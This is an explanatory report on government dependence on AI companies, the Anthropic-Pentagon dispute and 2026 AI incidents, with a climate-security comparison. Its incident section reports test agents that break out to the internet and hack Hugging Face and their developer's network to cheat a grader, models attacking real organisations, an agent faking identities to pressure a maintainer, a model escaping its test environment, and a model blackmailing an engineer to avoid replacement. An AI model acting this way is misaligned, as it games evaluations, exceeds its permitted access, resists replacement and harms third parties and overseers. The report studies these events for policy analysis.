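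## How governments depend on AI companies to understand frontier AI

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency were told that AI agents had carried out the attack. In a real crisis, officials would probably have to get much of that information from the company that built the agents. Private companies own the most capable models, run most of the tests on them and employ most of the people who understand them. Governments may discount the risk of losing control of AI because they see mainly what these companies show them.

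### From the first briefing to a government test

Officials often first hear about a new model from its developer. Before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to its Mythos model in April 2026, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a briefing, the company chooses which results to present and who attends. Officials can ask questions but can't test the model themselves.

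Governments also get information from other companies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, that it was concerned about safety issues at Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so its motives would have been hard to judge.

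Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a model. Some reports include unflattering results, such as models deceiving their testers, but the company picks the tests and decides what to leave out. Officials can look for contradictions between reports, but they can't confirm a result without access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence to replace "institutional faith".

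Access to AI models before release lets government testers ask their own questions. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Each company still decides whether to take part and which version of its model to hand over.

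"Access" can also mean very different things. Defense One (2026) explains that the NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government network, or receive it for security testing. Testers who can only send questions to a company's service see little beyond the answers. With a copy of the model's parameters, they could look for hidden triggers or retrain the model to check whether it had been deliberately underperforming. An NSA official discussing the matter in August did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system.

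Industry sometimes also supplies the tests that agencies use to assess AI models. DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership between the center and the company Scale AI, is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may be sound, but the government needs staff who can check whether it is.

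Once an agency buys a model, it can learn things the developer doesn't know. The California court found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers independently evaluate each new version of Anthropic's Claude before operational use, comparing its responses with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't supervise these evaluations and can't see what military users ask. It also can't read the risk score that the government version of Claude records for each prompt. The Pentagon therefore has evidence that no company has about how a frontier model behaves in classified work. It hasn't said publicly whether anyone searches that evidence for signs of misalignment.

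### The testers' resources

The American testing center has little funding and few staff. An Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, puts the funding at less than $15 million and the staff at roughly 30. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year, which is ten times the AP's figure for the center.

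| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | About 30 | $10 million (ABC News) or less than $15 million (KEYT) | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, by its own 2025 figure | About $80 million, implied by the one-eighth comparison | Voluntary cooperation with leading developers |
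| NSA Super Intelligence Security Center (formerly AI Security Center) | Not public | Not public | Depends on cooperation or purchase |

Although CAISI has a small budget, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But no federal agency or company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

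The government caused some of this dependence itself. In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CNN adds that the center was also barred from meeting with other agencies. While these restrictions lasted, officials elsewhere in the government would have had to rely more on AI companies to learn about new models.

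In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In a letter that month, the Republican senator Budd (2026) supported the center, arguing in part that its research makes American AI more competitive.

More money would not automatically produce more work on loss of control. The center's agreements, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarizes, focus on the same misuse risks as its public mission. The British institute went further in 2025 when it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto new computers and keep running there.

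The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center concentrates on adversaries. Its web page defines its field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That could easily include misalignment, but the next sentence limits the work to "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". In September the NSA and two other agencies issued an advisory about Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

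### What the June order lets the NSA do

The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the NSA the central role in deciding which AI models the government should pay attention to. Several agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

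The designation alone doesn't require a developer to do anything. Under the White House text, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also doesn't give the NSA power to demand a model, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing.

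The order is relevant to loss of control because a model that can break into well-defended computers has one of the skills it would need to escape. But a test of that skill doesn't show whether the model would use it without being asked, a propensity that Bengio and colleagues list as a separate condition. A model with moderate hacking skills and a strong tendency to deceive its overseers might never become a covered model.

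Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government still has considerable leverage over companies through contracts, research money and export controls.

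The US government has used its leverage over AI companies. After Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, the Commerce Department issued an export ban that forced the company to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, according to the television station KQ2. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Fable has since returned to the market. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to partners the government had approved. A government with strong powers but few testers can easily swing between trusting a company and shutting down its product, because it has little capacity to determine which response is warranted.

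### When the state owned the laboratories

Officials were in a different position with nuclear weapons. The American government owned the wartime laboratories and factories and everything they produced. Universities and companies ran many of the sites and employed most of the scientists, but they worked to the government's orders and had no other customer for a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on producing fissile material and treated weapons information as secret from the moment anyone created it.

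In 1952 the government also opened a second weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California, whose scientists competed with those at Los Alamos and could criticize their designs. An official with doubts about a warhead could consult a rival team with the same secrets and comparable equipment. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent to that team is a competing company.

State ownership of the nuclear program didn't guarantee honest advice. The Atomic Energy Commission played down the dangers of fallout from its Nevada tests in the 1950s, and it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974. But officials in charge of a state program can at least order its experts to run a different test, which the NSA can't do with a model it has only borrowed.

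### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over two contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude under those terms since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. It dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

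Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is directly relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, based on how the company's models behaved and failed. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), the Pentagon said it didn't intend to pursue either use that Anthropic had ruled out, but wouldn't let a supplier forbid lawful uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared the same limits, though OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

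Tensions worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, according to a senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Pentagon leaders took this as a sign that the company might interfere with an operation. Amodei later assured them that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

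On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel its cooperation. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3. The next day, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

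Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 under a broader 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

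The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that month that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely.

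The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Yet *US Security Agency Leverages Claude Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (Alger, 2026) summarizes reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos.

### Who limits a model once it is in use

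Both courts' accounts help show who controls the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Anthropic cannot open, change or switch off a copy that the Pentagon is running, and its ban on autonomous warfare was only a written rule. Day to day, only the Pentagon can decide what the model may do, or stop it. But the developer shapes each new version's behavior in training, and the appeals court reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, which gives the developer frequent chances to influence how the Pentagon's models behave.

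The Pentagon has a serious argument for deciding alone. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't plan if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Michael said one Anthropic proposal would have required officials to phone the company for permission to make an exception. Elected governments normally decide how to fight, and a company's judgment about war has no special authority. NSPM-11's vendor clauses later made the Pentagon's position general policy.

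Anthropic was well placed to judge Claude's reliability, however, because it had trained the model and studied how it fails. In the February meeting, according to an undisputed account in the California case, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. If a supplier that reports a weakness may be replaced by one that stays silent, other suppliers have less reason to report weaknesses. The Pentagon might then hear fewer warnings even though its models were no safer.

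The government used the vocabulary of AI safety in its case against Anthropic. Michael warned of a "black box" that could "drift" or contain hidden biases while under the control of "a hostile party". During the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Yet the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Officials took an AI system's unpredictability very seriously once they could attribute it to a hostile supplier, although the models that replace Claude are unpredictable too.

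Switching suppliers may add some risk for a while. Scientific American observes that every model fails in its own way, and operators learn how it behaves over months of use. They have to start again with a new model.

### Whether the companies cause the discount

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry leads its regulator to serve the industry's interests. In a classic 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that companies often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The law professor James Kwak later described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its experts, share their background or keep meeting them. Cultural capture fits AI better because officials can absorb a company's assumptions without anyone offering them a favor.

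In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and nine mentioned information management, meaning control over what policymakers learn. These are experts' impressions and don't measure how much influence companies have. The interviews also concerned regulation, while the Pentagon is mainly a customer. Because it can ruin a supplier, it isn't captured by the industry in the usual sense.

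AI companies use rivalry with China in their lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In its 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI also cited Chinese competition as a reason to let American companies train on copyrighted material. Anthropic cites China too, mainly to argue for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

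Industry figures also hold advisory posts. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged a large increase in spending to stay ahead of China. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including senior people from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Such advisers have knowledge that officials need, but they are also likely to see adopting AI as the natural response to a problem.

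The June order is the clearest case of influence on a decision. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order gave the government 30 days.

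The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that to prove capture, a researcher must show that the industry intended and worked for a change, and that policy moved away from the public interest as a result. The calls and the shorter period meet part of this test. Whether 30 days harms the public depends on how long good testing takes, which nobody has established. Even if the industry did weaken the order and so got the government to do less, that doesn't show that it persuaded officials the danger was small.

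Much of what AI companies tell officials suggests the risk is serious, so officials who simply believed the companies would worry more about losing control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Industry support helped save the American testing center from cuts in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), and OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the center more money.

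Some officials think the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests. In October 2025 Sacks, then in the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, an established company exaggerates the danger to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and advertises the power of its product at the same time. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, then under Bayes' rule the warning should not change an official's estimate of the danger.

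A company's warning should count for more when the company risks losing money by giving it. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by insisting that its own model wasn't ready for autonomous warfare. The refusal may have won it customers and admirers elsewhere, but few companies would risk losing a major customer by inventing a defect in their own product. The Pentagon still treated the statement mainly as a bid for power.

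Dependence on AI companies does not fully explain why officials discount the risk of losing control of AI, because they responded differently to two disclosures from the same company. In the spring of 2026, within a month of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, the administration had expanded pre-release testing and was considering approval requirements that it had previously opposed. No comparable change had followed Anthropic's May 2025 report that its Claude Opus 4 model, in a staged test, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The Mythos disclosure concerned hacking, a danger officials already associated with foreign enemies.

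Governments can check a company's claim that its model found a flaw in a web browser more easily than a claim that a model pursued a goal nobody gave it. A government engineer can look at the browser's code to see whether the flaw is there. To find out why a model behaved as it did, an agency needs the model, the details of the test and skilled staff, and the American testing center has only about 30 people.

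## How governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence that AI models would act against their developers' wishes came from staged tests, which officials could dismiss as artificial. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models they were testing had broken into, or tried to tamper with, real systems unrelated to the tests. If governments had neglected loss of control because it lacked a precedent, these disclosures should have changed their behavior. Members of Congress proposed stronger laws, but the steps that American defense and intelligence agencies took publicly still mostly concerned adversaries.

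### Models that acted outside their tests

The most serious case occurred at OpenAI while it was measuring how well its models could break into software. It had tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. AI agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet and left messages for one another. Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. By July 19 they had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

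The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most already had the correct answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the hacking could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued anyway. In one case, they continued after another agent told them to go ahead.

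The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models mostly assumed the real targets were part of the exercise. But in the worst case, an older model recognized that a company's systems were probably real and kept attacking them.

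In late July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions during tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. These cases were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so no model had escaped.

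Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from a test environment that the British institute had developed. The American firm Frontier Security announced the escape on August 6, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that the model did not go on to hack anyone else.

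Most of these facts come from the organizations whose models or tests failed. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI case independently, and Anthropic and the British institute planned for METR to review theirs. Other cases may be undisclosed. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". It also cites a warning by Redwood's chief scientist that companies feel less pressure to disclose incidents that harm no outsiders.

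### How much control people lost

None of these incidents was a strict loss of control, which would be permanent. The British institute ended its test runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI stopped its runs, restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. The three attacks that Anthropic found in old records were already over, and in one of them the model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. The disclosed damage is far below the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control, so the incidents count as deviations on Apollo Research's scale.

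People were slow to notice the attacks. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face at any time, but for about a week it did not know about the attack.

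OpenAI believes that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. Both suggest that fairly ordinary precautions help a lot. But the British institute thought that the difference between failure and success was small in several cases and depended on people being alert, which may not be enough against a more capable agent. OpenAI could also cut off access to its model because nobody outside the company had a copy, which no developer can do after releasing a model for anyone to download.

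### A false report about a Chinese ship

The American military also had a near miss that spring, but the public didn't learn of it until September. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the armed forces during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

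An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyze the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of CNN's story, adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, somebody checked the report and found the mistake.

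One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The account depends on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Boarding a Chinese ship might not have led to war, but the risk was serious.

Both the chatbot and the people using it were at fault. The chatbot's error would have done little harm if the analyst had checked the answer. Formatting the answer as a finished report probably made matters worse, because officers expect such a document to have been vetted already. This was overreliance on a faulty tool rather than loss of control, since nothing suggests that the chatbot had a goal of its own or that anyone was unable to stop it. Still, the case weakens the common reassurance that a person will review an AI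 system's advice, because several people accepted the advice and aircraft took off.

### What each part of government did

The table lists the main public steps from June to early December 2026.

| Body | Date | Step | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense and intelligence | July 28 | British testers brief the National Cyber Security Centre | Models exceeding their limits |
| Defense and intelligence | August | The head of U.S. Special Operations Command warns about deception with AI | Rivals and other hostile actors |
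| Defense and intelligence | September | The NSA and two other agencies issue an advisory on Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs | Rivals |
| Congress | June 25 | A House member introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act | Significant AI risks and incidents |
| Congress | September | Three senators request investigations of military AI failures | Errors and hasty adoption |
| Congress | By December 4 | Members put forward three major proposals on frontier AI | Dangerous models |
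| State attorneys general | October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users |
| White House | August | Officials finish a voluntary framework for testing models | Hacking ability |

The British response involved the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, within a day. The institute also cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

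In May, before the incidents, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) described some top American officers as cautious about AI. But in August, when Admiral Frank Bradley of Special Operations Command spoke to an international audience about the dangers of AI, he talked about hostile actors who use it to make people doubt what is true, Defense One reports. He spoke only months after the special operations headquarters in the Pacific produced its false report.

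The US government responded similarly to Kimi K3. In July it accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model and using banned chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). NIST reports that the government's testing center found Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks "when directed to do so", which is a finding about misuse. Both steps came about two weeks before Frontier Security's announcement, so they don't prove that officials ignored the escape. But when the center updated its evaluation on August 12, the finding still concerned what the model could do on an attacker's orders.

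The armed forces may have tightened the limits on their own AI systems without announcing it, but they also had reasons to keep adopting AI. On August 4, the day the British institute published its findings, Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported on a new Chinese system that helps commanders choose targets for mass air attacks.

A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents. CNAS recommended it after the Hugging Face attack, but Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced it almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

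In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the main intelligence and defense panels, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) quotes their concern that agencies had "prioritized acceleration of AI". The senators cited the ship and a strike at Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated map data. The evidence on the strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error for the more than 150 deaths.

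Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three broader proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
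- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

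The SAFE AI Act fits the summer's incidents best. Hugging Face was a third party harmed by an action nobody intended, and evaluators inside a company might notice such behavior while a model is still in testing. Requiring approval only at release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. All three proposals rely on a civilian department, so they could become law without giving the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies any new duty to control their own models.

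**The states and the White House.** The state attorneys general sued over different dangers. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The White House finished its testing framework in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but its June order had already set a 60-day deadline. Trump chose the director of national intelligence as AI czar, which links AI policy more closely to security but doesn't show which AI dangers will take priority.

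### A control problem or a cybersecurity problem

There is some evidence that the incidents put loss of control on the security agenda. OpenAI first called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Five weeks later, it called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. CNAS, which advises on defense, called the attack a clear example of misalignment and wanted the government to oversee models that companies use only internally. AISI described "a shift in the risk landscape", in which harm can come from capable agents as well as people who misuse them.

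The same organizations also gave officials grounds to treat the incidents as ordinary cybersecurity. The British institute's main advice to the public was "standard cyber hygiene". Anthropic considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind, a former Homeland Security official, objected to any talk of AI escaping. People had lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment and supplied the tool that reached the internet. Siskind argued that somebody could have reviewed and prevented each of those decisions.

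Siskind is right about responsibility, and habitually blaming the machine would excuse companies too easily. But better isolation doesn't change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible had tried more often to cheat by probing computer systems as its training went on, and that training had then reinforced these attempts. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. An agency that bought such a model and only repaired its own network would still have a model that tends to look for ways around its limits.

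The public evidence suggests that think tanks and some members of Congress treated the incidents as a problem of controlling AI, while American security agencies remained focused on hostile users and foreign companies. This fits the idea that agencies respond most readily to AI dangers that involve an adversary. It is only weak evidence against the idea that they are waiting for a precedent, because the incidents did so little damage that they may not have qualified as one.

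Too much else happened in 2026 to attribute the political changes to the incidents alone. In the spring, Goldstein predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that political deadlock over AI safety would probably last for years. Around the same time, Anthropic's Mythos model began to change minds in the White House. The war with Iran made military AI a public controversy, Trump prepared to discuss AI with Xi Jinping in September, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. AI also kept improving, and by November 19 the defense press was running stories such as Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), about experts who thought superintelligence might arrive within a year. Any of these could have led to tougher bills without an attack on Hugging Face.

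The senators' letter has the clearest cause, because it names the events that prompted it: a missile strike and a false report about a ship. No AI system had escaped anyone's control in either case.

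## Historical comparison: climate change as a security threat

Climate change, like the loss of control of AI, is a hazard with no enemy behind it, and security agencies have dealt with it for much longer. The US Navy funded research on climate change in the 1950s, and by 2021 both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were planning for its effects. In 2025 the Trump administration removed it from their official priorities. Over those seven decades, the agencies readily studied how warming would affect their missions but did much less about its causes, and the Pentagon fought an early attempt to limit its own fuel use.

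### Submarines and spy satellites

The oceanographer Roger Revelle did some of the Navy's early research on global warming. When he asked Congress for money in 1956, he explained how warming could benefit the Soviet Union, even though no enemy was causing it. According to Crawford's *The US Navy and Climate Change*, he testified that if the Arctic Ocean became navigable, the Russians would gain about 2,000 miles of usable coastline and become a great maritime nation.

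In 1990 Terry Kelley wrote a paper at the Naval War College on what climate change would mean for the Navy. Changes in the sea's temperature and salinity alter how sound travels, which could affect the sonar used to hunt submarines. Rising water might move some landing beaches 100 kilometers inland. Kelley wanted the Navy to lead the Pentagon's research and redesign its ships and bases. The Cold War was ending and politicians wanted a "peace dividend", so he also urged the Navy to plan for climate change before other parts of government claimed the money.

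The intelligence agencies got involved because they had data that scientists wanted. American spy satellites had been photographing the Soviet bloc since 1960, and their pictures also showed changes in ice, water and vegetation. The CIA declined to release them when President Jimmy Carter raised the idea in 1978. It was more receptive when Senator Al Gore asked in 1990, because it was looking for new missions after the Cold War. About 70 scientists received high-level security clearances under a program later named MEDEA, according to *The MEDEA Program*, by two participants, Baker and Zall. In 1995 President Bill Clinton released more than 800,000 images.

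The agencies had aimed the satellites at military targets, so much of the imagery was useless for studying the environment. They agreed to take about 1,800 new pictures of "non-traditional targets", such as glaciers and sea ice, and the cleared scientists helped choose what to photograph. A defense ministry could give AI researchers a similar role with the logs of its own models, which intelligence officers don't normally examine.

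In late 1993 Gore, by then vice president, arranged for the scientists to become a permanent advisory group. The program ended in 2001, resumed in 2008 with help from Senator Dianne Feinstein, and ended again in 2015. During the first gap, the satellites kept photographing Arctic sea ice for eight years because nobody canceled their instructions. Defense One's *CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program* (2015) reports that the second closure came days after President Barack Obama called climate change an "indisputable" security threat, so a president's support evidently doesn't guarantee that a program will last. The CIA said the projects were complete.

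### Retired officers and the "threat multiplier"

In April 2007 CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, published a report written with advice from 11 retired generals and admirals. The officers acknowledged that climate change, unlike most conventional threats, does not involve a single entity acting at a specific time. They called it a "threat multiplier", a hazard that makes existing dangers worse. In their account, drought and crop failure would weaken governments that were already struggling. Extremists would exploit the disorder, and the United States might have to send troops or aid.

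The phrase was useful because this chain of events ended in work the armed forces already did. Officers could accept the phrase without taking on a new mission or agreeing about what caused the warming. It also met the main requirement of securitization theory by naming something under threat that its audience already had a duty to protect.

Loss of control could enter defense planning in the same way. Commanders already worry about accidental escalation, failed communications and units that can't fight without their software, and a misaligned model could make all of these worse. But this framing would cover only bounded loss of control, because human extinction doesn't multiply some other threat and no existing mission covers it.

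The retired officers were also hard to dismiss as environmental campaigners. Their chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, had led the Army. The Center for Climate & Security (2024) quotes his reply to people who wanted certainty from climate science: "We never have 100 percent certainty." He said that if commanders wait for it, something bad will happen on the battlefield. Michael Klare, who wrote a book on the Pentagon's climate work, said in The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's All Hell Breaking Loose Scenario for Climate Change* that he turned to the subject partly because the debate in Washington was frozen.

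It is hard to tell how many minds the officers changed, because scientists, allies and members of Congress were making the same case. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who co-wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, could play a similar role for AI. But Sullivan could cite a trend that scientists had measured for decades, and there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping control for Shanahan to cite.

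### What Congress required

The officers recommended that the intelligence agencies formally assess climate change, and Democrats in the House tried to require it by law. The agencies had already begun a smaller study after reviewing their priorities in 2006. According to *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (Fingar, 2008), they upgraded the study when Congress drafted the requirement. Thomas Fingar, then the top official for intelligence analysis, presented the results to Congress in June 2008.

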